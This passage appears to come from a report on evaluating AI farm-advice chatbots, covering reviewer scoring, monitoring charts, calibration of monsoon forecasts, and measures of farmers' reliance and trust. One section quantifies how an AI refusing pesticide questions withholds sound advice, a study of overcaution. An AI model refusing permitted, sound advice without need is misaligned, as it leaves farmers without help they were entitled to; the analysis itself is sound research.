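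*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* describes several such safeguards in Digital Green's review routine. The team built the routine to produce reference answers, but a deployer could use most of it on live conversations. Reviewers score each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance. Two people independently score 20% of the answers, spread across crops and types of question. If their scores differ by more than one point on any criterion, a senior agronomist decides.

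Another 10% of the queue consists of answers that the team has scored before. If a reviewer now scores them higher or lower, the reviewer's standards have drifted, and regular group sessions correct this. An answer is rejected, whatever its other scores, if it recommends a banned pesticide, omits safety instructions, or is insensitive about gender.

The team would need to change how it selects questions. Favouring common questions, neglected topics and low-confidence answers is a sensible way to find faults, but it produces an unrepresentative sample, so it cannot show how common those faults are. To estimate the rate, a deployer needs a separate random sample, stratified or not.

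Repeated items also need adapting when harm is rare. If they come from ordinary traffic, almost none will be harmful, so a reviewer who has stopped noticing wrong doses will pass the check. The deployer should plant answers it knows to be harmful. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 95% of these and a tired one catches 70%. If the deployer steps in whenever a reviewer misses two or more out of ten, it will step in for the tired reviewer about 85% of the time and for the careful one about 9% of the time.

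Double reading can also help estimate how many harmful answers both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 harmful answers in a batch, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. If they work independently, the batch contains about 12 × 10 / 8 = 15 harmful answers. Together they have found 14, so about one remains. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate of missed answers is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, such as a dose that looks normal but is wrong for the farmer's district.

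### Noticing a sudden change

A yearly rate of harmful answers can hide two weeks in which they were unusually common. A new model version, a reworded prompt (the standing instructions that the deployer gives the model) or a replaced document can change thousands of answers overnight. Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to notice when a machine starts making more faulty parts, and the same method works for noticing when a model starts giving more harmful answers.

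The chart plots a rate week by week, with a line above and a line below its normal range. For a share *p̄* of *n* items, the lines are usually at *p̄* ± 3√(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*). Confirmed harmful answers are too few to plot, but the judge's flags are common enough, and false alarms matter less here because their rate is roughly constant. In the example, the service gives about 1,440 pesticide answers a week and the judge normally flags 47 of them, so the lines correspond to about 27 and 67 flags a week.

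If an update triples the share of harmful pesticide answers, the judge will flag about 83 answers a week, and the chart will almost certainly show the increase in the first week. If the share only doubles, the judge will flag about 65, which is inside the chart's lines. The chart then has roughly a 37% chance of raising the alarm in any one week, and until it does, about 23 extra farmers a week will get a harmful answer.

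A cumulative sum chart is better at catching moderate changes like this. Each week, the deployer subtracts a reference value, here 56, from the number of flags and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. In normal weeks the total stays near zero. Three weeks in a row with 65 flags raise the total to 9, 18 and then 27, above a limit of 20, even though no single week looked alarming.

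An alarm can occur even when the advice has not got worse. When the rains bring an outbreak, farmers ask harder questions about pests, and the flag rate may rise. A new model may also write in a style that the judge flags more often, which is the instability that Fiedler found. An agronomist can usually tell whether the advice has got worse by reading about 50 of the new flags. If 39% of flags used to be real and now only 10% are, the judge's behaviour has probably changed more than the advice. A fall below the lower line is also worth checking, because the judge may have stopped working.

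To catch a bad update before farmers see it, the deployer can have the old and new versions answer the same few thousand stored questions, then ask agronomists to read only the pairs of answers that differ in product, dose or timing. Because the questions are identical, seasonal changes in what farmers ask can't explain any difference. The deployer has to save the version of the model, prompt, documents and judge with every answer. It should also keep the judge fixed between planned changes, or it won't know whether a shift in results came from the advice model or the judge.

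### How often human advisers are wrong

An error rate for an AI service means little without the error rate of the advice farmers would otherwise get. The most thorough evidence on that advice is about pesticide sellers. For *Pesticide misuse among small Andean farmers stems from pervasive misinformation by retailers*, Struelens, Rivera and colleagues (2022) worked with local farmers and agronomy students who made 1,489 undercover visits to sellers in Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. Each visitor showed the seller a photograph of a common pest, told a realistic invented story about a field, and asked what to use and how much. Right after the visit, the visitor repeated the advice to a researcher, and the team compared it with the products' official datasheets.

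Only 11.8% of the recommendations were right at every step. About 23% of sellers misidentified the pest, and 49% recommended a product that was not meant for that pest on that crop. When the product was suitable, a third of the doses were too high, by up to eight times, and 19% were too low.

The 88% of advice counted as wrong was not necessarily harmful. The study counted a slightly low dose as wrong, as well as any product whose datasheet did not mention the crop, and datasheets often omit minor crops. Potatoes accounted for 93% of the correct recommendations. The study also left out products missing from the official databases, some of which may have come from the black market, and this could make the sellers' advice look better than it was.

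Sellers may also give different advice to different customers. In an audit experiment in China by Chen and Bai, 79.8% of sellers recommended more than the label's maximum dose to simulated customers who relied entirely on them. The share fell to 51.6% when sellers learned that the customer would read the label, so evidently many sellers knew the right dose or could have checked it. In Uganda, 97% of dealers told interviewers that advising customers was their responsibility, but only 27% of the 94 undercover shoppers who bought pesticides got any advice, so interviewing advisers is a poor way to establish a baseline.

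Plant clinics keep written records that experts can check much as they would chat logs. CABI, an international agricultural organisation, supports these clinics in many countries. A farmer brings in a sick plant, and a trained "plant doctor" diagnoses it, writes a prescription and keeps a copy. Experts reviewed the registers of five Ugandan clinics for 2006–2010 and accepted 44% of the diagnoses fully or partly. They rated 10% of the advice on four major problems as best practice, 82% as partially effective and 8% as ineffective. For clinics around Beijing in 2014–2016, experts judged about 95% of the advice valid.

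Better-trained plant doctors may explain part of that gap, but so may the checks. The Beijing experts, who never saw the plants, accepted a diagnosis if it matched the symptoms on the form and was plausible for the crop and region. An agronomist reading a chatbot's transcript can't see the plant either, and will approve an answer that fits the farmer's description even if the description is mistaken. Growers' accounts also suggested that the forms were incomplete, because plant doctors gave fuller advice aloud than on paper. A contributor to the PlantwisePlus Blog (2023) suggests that software could sort such records by type of advice by searching their free-text boxes for keywords, but adds that the data are reliable only if people fill in the checkboxes consistently.

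These figures come from different countries, questions and definitions of a mistake, so a deployer can't directly compare its own rate of one in 1,000 with the Andean 88%. The closest AI figure is the Ghanaian system's 94%, which was also based on meeting every rule, but a model judge scored it on simulated cases. A fair comparison would put the same questions to the AI service, nearby dealers and extension officers, and have agronomists grade all the answers by one standard without knowing where each came from. A farm call centre that records its calls could supply transcripts for the same grading.

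Measuring the human error rate for comparison takes few visits because human errors are so common. If dealers are wrong half the time, 100 undercover visits measure their error rate to within about 10 percentage points. The visitors should ask for the exact dose and write down whatever unit the dealer uses. In the Andes, sellers often gave doses in spoonfuls or bottle caps, and the researchers needed a local conversion table to tell whether the dose was right.

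## Whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy

An adviser who is wrong one time in ten does much less harm if farmers can tell which answers are doubtful. Calibration is the match between how confident the advice sounds and how often it is right. It is easiest to measure when confidence is given as a number, as in many weather forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a service tells 100 villages there is a 70% chance the rains will start within ten days, and this happens in 50 of them. A well-calibrated forecast would have come true in about 70 villages, so this one was overconfident by 20 percentage points.

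The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For *n* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Each of the 50 villages with rain contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and each of the others contributes 0.7² = 0.49, so the average is 0.29. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. A forecast of 50% for every village would have scored 0.25. The extra 0.04 is the penalty for overconfidence, and equals the square of the 20-point gap (0.2²).

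A forecast of 50% everywhere would have been perfectly calibrated in this example, but it would not have helped farmers decide when to plant. Suppose instead that the service gave 50 villages an 80% chance of the rains coming and the other 50 a 20% chance, and that the rains came to 40 villages in the first group and 10 in the second. That forecast is also perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.16 because it distinguishes villages where the rains were more likely from those where they were less likely.

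A reliability diagram isolates calibration. The evaluator groups forecasts by stated probability, then plots each group's average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share that came true on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. For example, if forecasts made at 70% come true 50% of the time, their point falls below the diagonal.

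Neighbouring villages get their rain from the same weather, so 100 villages may amount to only two or three independent observations. A forecaster therefore needs many seasons or widely separated places to measure calibration.

A gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy can cost a farmer money. Suppose planting now earns her $30 more than waiting if the rains have really come, and costs her $60 in lost seed if they haven't. Planting pays if the chance that they have come is above two thirds. If the system puts that chance at 70%, she plants, expecting to gain $3 on average. If the true chance is 50%, she loses $15 on average. A neighbour with some irrigation might lose only $20 of seed, so for him planting pays above 40%, and he should plant at either 50% or 70%. At 50%, the same instruction to both farmers would therefore be wrong for one of them.

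### India's monsoon forecasts

In 2025, the Indian government texted farmers AI forecasts that gave probabilities. Two teams that share many members have published how they chose and tested the models.

*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI weather models and one conventional physics-based model on past monsoons. Some models produce an ensemble, which is many slightly different runs of the same forecast. If 21 of 30 runs predict that the rains will set in during a given week, the raw probability is 70%. Nearly all the models predicted the start of the rains better than the historical average date did, up to about 15 days ahead, but the ensembles were generally overconfident.

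In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) corrected this by combining two of the AI models with over a century of Indian rain-gauge records. They used a statistical model fitted to past seasons to estimate how often each combination of forecasts had come true, and set the probabilities accordingly. The resulting forecasts were well calibrated on reliability diagrams for 2000–2024 and 1965–1978.

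The evaluation also used a harder baseline than usual. In one area of central India, the historical record alone gives a 9% chance that the monsoon will arrive in the week after 26 June. If it has not arrived by then, which a farmer can see, the chance rises to 42%. A forecast that beats only the 9% may be worse than the farmer's own judgement. In 2000–2024, the combined forecast's Brier score one week ahead was about 15% better than the harder baseline, and the advantage shrank at longer lead times but lasted out to four weeks. In 1965–1978 it was smaller and lasted three weeks. The AI models had trained on many of the years in the later period, so that result may somewhat overstate the forecast's accuracy.

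The 2025 monsoon was hard to forecast. It reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the dry spell, and their Brier score was about 20% better than that of predictions based on the historical record.

The number of farmers reached is a poor measure of how thoroughly the forecasts were tested, because the 38.8 million recipients lived in 28 grid squares, each about 200 kilometres across, and everyone in a square got the same probability. In seven squares, the rains had already set in, by the researchers' agricultural definition, before the first message went out. That leaves at most 21 usable squares from one season, which is much weaker evidence on calibration than the 25 earlier seasons. The team posted its forecasts in a public archive as it produced them, so anyone can score them.

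IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* reports that 31–52% of farmers in phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar said they had adjusted their planting decisions after the forecasts. The excerpt of the results that the minister gave parliament mentions no comparison group, and farmers change their plans every year as the weather develops.

In 2026 the India Meteorological Department began making local forecasts itself, using a new model that combines AI with conventional models. Every Wednesday it gives probabilities for up to four weeks ahead in 3,196 blocks (sub-districts) across 15 states and one union territory. According to Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026), the minister put the model's error margin at around four days. According to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*,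 Telangana sends the forecasts to farmers by WhatsApp as text, voice notes and images, and Development Innovation Lab-India is the evaluation partner.

A margin of four days can't be scored for calibration unless the forecaster also states how often the true date should fall inside it. The department's separate forecast for Kerala, where the monsoon first reaches the mainland, named 26 May 2026 (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*). In *Monsoon* (2026), Deccan Chronicle complained that the rains came about five days after the four-day margin ended. One such miss is enough to refute a margin that should always hold, but is no surprise if the margin should hold nine years in ten.

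### What farmers did with a forecast

A randomised experiment in Telangana provides better evidence that forecasts change farmers' plans. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) assigned 250 villages to receive a monsoon forecast, receive an offer of insurance, or serve as a comparison group. The forecast arrived about 40 days before the rains, early enough for farmers to change what they would plant and how much they would spend.

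Farmers adjusted their plans towards the forecast, whether it was better or worse than they had expected. Those who had expected a shorter season than the forecast cultivated more land, added crops and spent 34% more before harvest, according to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025). Those who had been too optimistic reduced the land they cultivated by nearly a quarter and their fertiliser by about a third, according to Down To Earth's *How accurate long-range forecasts of monsoon onset can be climate adaptation tool*, which describes an early version of the study.

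J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports that a forecast on which farmers stake a great deal was right in each of the previous ten years but about 73% of the time over fifty. A forecast that is 73% accurate would be right ten years in a row only about 4% of the time. Perhaps the forecast has improved, or the recent run was partly luck. A farmer told only about the last ten years would probably trust it too much.

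### Confidence in a chat answer

A chatbot's answer about a sick plant seldom includes a probability, so a deployer has to obtain one in some other way. The simplest is to score the wording. The deployer assigns a probability to each kind of phrase, has agronomists grade the answers, and compares the two. For example, with 300 graded answers:

| Wording | Assigned confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
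| No hedge | 95% | 200 | 170 (85%) |
| "Probably" | 75% | 60 | 45 (75%) |
| "It may be" | 50% | 40 | 22 (55%) |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers, is (200 × 10 + 60 × 0 + 40 × 5) / 300, or about 7 points. The 10-point gap for unhedged answers is probably real, since chance would rarely move it by more than 5 points. The 5-point gap in the last row is too small to distinguish from chance with only 40 answers.

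Assigning numbers to words like "probably" is a weak point in measuring confidence, because the word may sound stronger in Hindi than in English, and a translation model may drop it altogether. The deployer should therefore score the wording the farmer hears and ask some farmers how they understand it. It should also score each important claim separately, because an answer can call its diagnosis uncertain and then give a spray dose as though the diagnosis were settled.

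A standing disclaimer, like the notice Wu overlooked in Chuzhou, doesn't improve calibration because it appears with right and wrong answers alike. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* proposes an evaluation protocol in which experts rate from 1 to 5 whether an answer admits its limits when there is little evidence or someone needs to look at the plant, but it reports no results. This check is useful, but a model that hedged every answer could score well on it, so the deployer also has to count how often the model hedges on answers that were plainly right.

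Another method is to ask the system the same question several times. If eight of ten answers recommend the same product at the same dose, the agreement is 80%, and the deployer can plot agreement against agronomists' grades on a reliability diagram. The deployer has to compare answers by meaning, since one may give a dose per litre and another the same dose per tank. If pesticide questions are 5% of traffic, asking each of those ten times and all others once adds about 45% to the cost of generating answers.

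Ten answers to the same question can agree and still be wrong. If the system fetches the same outdated manual every time, all ten may recommend the same banned insecticide. Weather ensembles can have a similar fault. One AI model in the monsoon comparison predicted dates well but probabilities poorly, and Masiwal and colleagues suggest that its runs may have been too similar, although the sample was also small. Rewording the question, or asking a second model that uses different documents, makes the answers more independent.

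### Knowing when to ask

Sometimes the system is uncertain because the question is incomplete. A farmer who writes "the leaves have yellow spots, which pesticide should I use?" has left out the crop. The system can fail by answering anyway, or by asking for details it doesn't need when a question is complete. A deployer should measure both error rates.

*KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bengali advisory system, from some of the researchers behind the KrishokChat test, that asks for the crop when a farmer's question omits it. On 200 real farmers' questions about treatment, the system asked for the crop in all 30 that omitted it and in none of the other 170. With no misses in 30 cases, the true miss rate could still be about 10%. The task is also easy, because a program only has to find a crop name in the text.

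It is harder to score whether the system should ask for a missing growth stage, soil type or location, because these facts matter only for some questions. A deployer can test whether a fact matters by having the system answer the same question with each plausible value of that fact. The system should ask only if the advice changes, for example between seedlings and flowering plants. Agronomists can then review these cases once and use them as a test set.

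KrishokTech applies a similar rule to photographs. Its image model gives each crop a score, and the system accepts the top crop if its score is at least 0.90 and leads the next by at least 0.20. Otherwise, it shows the farmer the two most likely crops if the top score is at least 0.40, and asks for another photograph if it is lower. Reza and colleagues caution that these cut-offs are not calibrated estimates of how often the model is correct for crops outside their data. A deployer could check the upper cut-off by collecting a few hundred accepted photographs from its own farmers and counting how many the model identified correctly.

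### Rules for doubtful answers

When the system's confidence is low, it can ask a question, give several possibilities with a way to check them in the field, withhold the dose, or pass the case to a person. A field check is often the most useful. If a maize plant turns yellow from the older, lower leaves upwards, the likely cause is a shortage of nitrogen. If the youngest leaves yellow first, a shortage of sulphur is more likely. A farmer can check this in a minute, and the result affects which fertiliser to buy.

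The protocol in *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* sets rules by subject. Besides its rule on pesticides, it includes these:

| Subject | What the model should do | What it should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Give possibilities, checking steps and advice to confirm locally | A definite diagnosis from text alone |
| Fertiliser and investment | Mention soil tests, crop stage and local conditions | Promising a fixed gain in yield or profit |
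| Government schemes | Explain the text, the authority and the dates | Deciding whether the farmer qualifies |
| Food safety | Answer conservatively and refer to a regulator | Helping to evade the rules |

Unlike confidence scores, fixed rules based on a question's subject still work when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. But they apply the same caution to a routine question about a common fertiliser as to an unusual one. Using both seems best, with fixed rules for dangerous subjects and confidence scores for the rest.

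KrishokTech enforces its rules in program code instead of relying on the language model to follow instructions. Its first check looks for dangerous chemicals, poisoning and crises. If it finds any, it refers the farmer to a farm helpline or the emergency number without generating an answer. Farmers often type Bengali in Latin letters, which made dangerous requests hard to detect. When the check recognised only formal spellings, it caught 1 of 85 dangerous requests written informally or indirectly. Once it converted the variants to standard terms, it caught all 85 and stopped none of 15 harmless questions. The researchers wrote the dangerous requests themselves, so real farmers may use other spellings.

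Next, if the crop is missing, the system asks for it. If the photograph shows a different crop from the one in the text, the system withholds chemical advice until the farmer chooses between them. This check caught 453 of 454 conflicts, 400 of them artificial. The system then searches only for passages about that crop. Without this restriction, 36.5% of searches returned at least one passage about another crop.

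After the model drafts an answer, a final check compares every dose with the official range and the retrieved passage, and deletes any sentence they do not support. The check removed 114 of 118 wrong doses that researchers had inserted and left all 38 correct answers unchanged. However, if another sentence still names the pesticide, the farmer may guess the dose, so it would be safer to replace the deleted sentence with the helpline number. None of these tests involved farmers acting on the advice.

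According to the World Internet Conference (2026), Green Shield, an open-source crop protection model from Nanjing Agricultural University and its partners, looks up each chemical in China's national pesticide register before it shows a recommendation. It checks the chemical against the banned list, the approved crops and the dose limits, and it blocks and corrects any suggestion that fails. This description comes from the developers and includes no test results. They are still running field tests.

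Checking recommendations against the register of approved products doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it can catch confident mistakes, but not a wrong diagnosis that leads to a legal product. For minor crops with few registered products, the check may block nearly everything, including treatments that local agronomists would accept. After a block, the system should report that it found no approved product rather than suggest another, which may be legal but useless against the pest. A deployer can measure how often the check blocks acceptable treatments by logging every block and having agronomists review a sample from each crop.

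### The price of refusing

Every refusal withholds some sound advice. Suppose a deployer puts 1,000 pesticide questions to its system ten times each, sorts them by agreement, and has agronomists grade the most common answer:

| Rule | Questions answered | Harmful answers given | Sound answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 62 | 0 |
| Answer if at least 7 of 10 agree | 850 | 32 | 120 |
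| Answer only if all 10 agree | 600 | 12 | 350 |

The first 150 refusals block 30 harmful answers and 120 sound ones, or four sound answers for each harmful one. The next 250 block 20 harmful answers and 230 sound ones, or more than eleven for each.

The value of even the first step depends on where the refused farmers go. The answers withheld from them were sound 80% of the time. Suppose an agronomist is always right and a dealer is right half the time, roughly as in the Andean audit. If a share *x* of the refused farmers reach an agronomist and the rest ask a dealer, they get sound advice with probability *x* + 0.5(1 − *x*), which exceeds 80% only if *x* is above 60%. For a farmer with no agronomist within reach, the refusal makes things worse however serious a mistake would be, provided the dealer's mistakes do as much harm as the system's.

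The result changes if a farmer who is refused an answer does nothing. Suppose sound advice saves $40 of crop. With four sound answers for each harmful one, answering is better than refusing as long as a harmful answer costs less than $160. A dose that might poison somebody could do far more harm than that, so the system should refuse to recommend it even when nobody else can help. Answering makes more sense when the risk is that a cheap foliar feed might not work, because the farmer would lose little.

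Referring cases to people also requires enough staff when the cases arrive. A service that receives 75,000 pesticide questions a year and refers 15% of them creates 11,250 cases. At ten minutes each, that is about one agronomist's working year. But if half of the cases arrive in the four weeks of a pest outbreak, the service needs about six agronomists then, or farmers will wait until the damage is done. KrishokTech shows the helpline number immediately, but Reza and colleagues note that the system can't guarantee that anyone will answer. A deployer should therefore record how many referred farmers reach a person and how long they wait. When the wait exceeds a day or two, the system could suggest non-chemical steps and a field check in the meantime, as KrishokTech already does while it waits for a farmer to name the crop.

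## Measuring whether farmers follow the advice and trust it

A system that flags its uncertain answers protects farmers only if they act on its sound answers and question the others. To measure whether they do, a deployer needs to distinguish trust, adoption and reliance, which surveys often merge. Trust is a farmer's belief that the system's advice is sound. Adoption means carrying out a recommended practice, whatever the reason. Reliance means acting on the system's advice, and it is appropriate when farmers follow good advice and reject bad advice.

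A farmer can rely on advice without trusting it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides the advice is still the best option. A farmer with nobody else to ask may treat a chatbot the same way. A farmer can also adopt a recommended practice without relying on the system, if she would have done it anyway. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, so it explained only 18% of the variation.

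### Right or wrong advice, followed or not

Suppose that agronomists grade the answers a service gave to 200 farmers, and the deployer then finds out who followed them:

| | Followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 112 | 48 | 160 |
| Wrong advice | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

A deployer that counts only adoption would report that 68% of farmers followed the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Here, 24 of the 40 farmers given incorrect advice followed it, so over-reliance is 60%, and 48 of the 160 given correct advice rejected it, so under-reliance is 30%. If 130 farmers had followed correct advice and 6 had followed incorrect advice, adoption would still be 68%, but over-reliance would be only 15%.

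The 60% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, because only 40 answers were wrong. If half of the 48 farmers counted in the 30% could not afford the inputs, more trust would not have changed what that half did, so the deployer should ask why each farmer did not act.

Recording only "followed" or "not followed" is also too crude for chat. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), most experiments on reliance use AI systems that predict a single label, which a person accepts or rejects. But a chat answer about yellowing coffee may tell the farmer to look for insects, apply fertiliser and improve the drainage. Scoring each instruction separately is better, since a farmer may follow two sound ones and skip a wrong one.

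### Recording the farmer's plan first

The table doesn't show what the advice changed. A before-and-after design does. The service asks what the farmer intends to do, gives its answer, and then records what the farmer decides. The same 200 farmers might divide like this:

| Advice | Farmer's plan before the advice | Farmers | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Same as the advice | 80 | 80 |
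| Sound | Different, and wrong | 80 | 32 |
| Wrong | Same as the advice | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Different, and sound | 30 | 14 |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 90 farmers whose plans already matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether they relied on the system or on themselves. They calculate two ratios from the others:

relative AI reliance = wrong plans corrected by sound advice / wrong plans that met sound advice = 32/80 = 40%

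relative self-reliance = sound plans kept despite wrong advice / sound plans that met wrong advice = 16/30 = 53%

Both rates would be 100% if farmers could always tell good advice from bad. In the first table, farmers appeared to follow 70% of sound advice, but they followed only 40% of it when doing so meant changing their minds. The advice made 32 unsound plans sound and 14 sound plans unsound, which raised the number of sound plans from 110 to 128.

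The ten farmers who had already planned the same mistake appear in neither ratio. A deployer should still count them, because a better answer might have prevented the mistake. They are also unlikely to spot the error themselves, since people tend to examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, according to research reviewed in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026).

Sometimes the farmer's plan and the advice are both wrong, in different ways. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applied the before-and-after design to advice from language models, counts following the advice in such cases as over-reliance if all wrong answers are equally bad. Mistakes on a farm are seldom equally bad, so an agronomist has to judge which would do more damage. Farmers who have no plan need to be counted separately.

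Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong half the time. Relative AI reliance was 30% when participants saw only the AI's verdict and 39% when the AI also highlighted the words it was based on, a gain of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly changed (72% without highlighting and 69% with it). Average trust was also similar (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the gain.

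### What the farmer could have known

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging people's decisions by whether the advice turned out to be right. A farmer who follows an answer that has a 95% chance of being right has made a good decision, even if the answer turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

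They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI. In the example, farmers disagreed with the system 110 times and followed it in 46 of those cases, or 42%. Suppose the farmers' only useful clue was whether the answer mentioned the crop's growth stage. Of the 110 answers, 70 mentioned it, and 65 of those were sound. Only 15 of the other 40 were sound. The best rule would be to follow the 70 and ignore the 40, which would leave 170 of the 200 farmers with sound plans, at a reliance level of 64%.

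The actual farmers had 128 sound plans, or 42 fewer. Guo and colleagues split such a shortfall in two by asking how well the ideal decision-maker would do at the farmers' own reliance level. If the farmers had still followed only 46 answers, but had picked them all from the 70 that mentioned the growth stage, about 149 would have had sound plans. The gap between 170 and 149 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the system too seldom. The gap between 149 and 128 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. (Guo and colleagues then divide both by the gap between the best rule and the better of two simple ones, always following the AI or always ignoring it. Here that is 170 − 160 = 10.)

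Telling farmers how often the system is right may reduce reliance loss, while discrimination loss calls for clues about which answers are doubtful, such as wording that hedges only when the system is unsure. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on law school admission questions. The original researchers had blamed over-reliance, but the reanalysis found that participants followed the AI only slightly too often and that nearly all the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

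They also measure losses by what is at stake, not by the number of mistakes. If each corrected plan is worth $40 and each spoiled plan costs $200, the advice in the example gained farmers $1,280 and cost them $2,800, even though it increased the number of sound plans.

Schemmer and colleagues' ratios are more practical for routine monitoring because they can be calculated from counts alone. Guo and colleagues' method requires the deployer to know what clues farmers had, and in a few hundred conversations some patterns that look like clues will be coincidences.

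### What the surveys find

The largest published surveys of farmers who use AI advice come from 60 Decibels, a company that interviews the users of social enterprises by phone. The figures on comprehension and missing inputs in the first section come from its study of the AIEP pilots in Kenya and Bihar. Collis and colleagues report an average net promoter score of about 60. This score is the percentage of people who rate their likelihood of recommending a service at 9 or 10, on a scale from 0 to 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or less. 60 Decibels' benchmarks for digital farm services are 46 worldwide, 40 in Bihar and 26 in Kenya. So farmers liked the pilots, even though many had trouble understanding the advice or getting the inputs it called for.

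60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) went further by checking what farmers did against what the system had told them. In July and August 2025, interviewers phoned 450 Kenyan users and reminded them of their last three questions. Neither the interviewers nor the farmers could see the system's answers during the call, so nobody could prompt the farmer with the right response. Analysts then compared the actions farmers described with the stored answers.

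| Finding | Share of farmers |
|---|---|
| Called the advice "very trustworthy" | 82% |
| Said they had applied some advice in the past 30 days | 70% |
| Remembered at least one of the three questions | 96% |
| Described an action or decision based on the answer | 66% |
| Described one that matched the answer at least partly | 49% |
| Described one that matched it completely | About 24% |

The last figure follows from the company's count that 39% of the 282 farmers who acted did exactly what the answer recommended. The share of farmers who followed the advice exactly is almost two thirds lower than the share who said they had applied it.

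Even the 49% may be too high. One farmer asked how many meals a day a dairy cow needs, and Farmer.Chat recommended two or three balanced ones. The farmer reported raising the cow's feed from 50 to 70 kilograms a day, adding young maize plants, and getting 22 litres of milk instead of 18. Farmer.Chat had not recommended these changes. About 23% of farmers had also apparently only learned something, such as a market price, without changing a practice.

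The sample probably favours enthusiasts. Only 19% of the people 60 Decibels tried to interview took part, and 51% of those who did had been to a university or polytechnic. If 70% of those interviewed had applied advice but only 30% of the others had, the share among everyone it tried to interview would be 38% (0.19 × 70% + 0.81 × 30%). The report's margin of error of about 4% covers only random sampling error, not differences between people who took part and people who didn't.

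Nobody graded the answers in the Kenyan study, so it cannot show whether farmers were right to follow them. 60 Decibels already had each farmer's question, the answer they received and what they reported doing. An agronomist could have graded the answers in a few weeks, which would have been enough to fill in the two-by-two table of whether the advice was correct and whether the farmer followed it.

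### Why satisfied farmers may have wrong answers

The Kenyan farmers who were most likely to recommend Farmer.Chat praised its detailed advice (76%) and quick replies (57%), though the plan that killed Wu's sesame in Chuzhou was also detailed and came quickly. A complete answer can still be wrong, but farmers who felt they had received one were much more likely to say they had become more confident in their decisions (86% against 48%).

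Farmers also rate the advice before they can know its result. *Beyond the Chat*, from the financial inclusion partnership CGAP, cites a 2024 survey by 60 Decibels in India in which 61% of women and 55% of men reported a better quality of life within 45 days. Few crops go from sowing to harvest in that time. The ratings may reflect relief at having somewhere to get advice, since 87% of the Kenyan users said they could not easily find a good alternative.

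Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes early results from tests in India and Kenya in which farmers' trust rose significantly when advice matched their experience and the messages they already received. Judging advice this way is sensible when local practice is sound, but otherwise it will lead farmers to trust advice that repeats local mistakes and doubt advice that corrects them.

A group that trusts the advice more may not understand or apply it more. In Kenya, 90% of women and 79% of men called Farmer.Chat very trustworthy, but women were less likely to find all the information easy to understand (58% against 66%) and no more likely to have applied it. Women were more likely to have come to the app through training sessions, which may have built trust in the trainers as much as in the advice.

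Satisfaction scores are still useful for finding farmers who are confused, frustrated or about to stop using the service. A deployer can collect them cheaply and use them this way, as long as it does not present them as evidence that the advice is good.

### Trust in AI and in human advisers

Farmers with good human advisers tend to prefer them to AI tools. *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools* (Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) reports an autumn 2024 survey of 250 German arable farmers about advice on spraying wheat against fungus. Farmers were told that a human adviser and an AI tool had past success rates of 85%, 90% or 95%, and chose how much they would pay for each one's advice. For most farmers, the tool had to outperform the adviser by 11–30% to seem equally valuable, and at equal performance it had to cost 21–56% less. A perfect tool would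 outperform an adviser with a 90% success rate by only about 11%, the bottom of that first range.

The farmers were making hypothetical choices, and they work in a country with plenty of professional advisers. A smallholder whose alternative is a dealer or nobody may well accept AI advice more readily. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, reports evidence that people both ignore AI that would help them and rely too heavily on deficient AI. The balance between these errors probably varies by farmer and by subject, so a deployer can learn little from an average trust score about which one to worry about.

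Good performance may not be enough to earn farmers' trust either. In a farm management competition, a plot that University of Nebraska researchers ran largely on ChatGPT-4o's decisions finished in the top third for yield. Yet the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that many producers prefer human experts even when automated tools are accurate.

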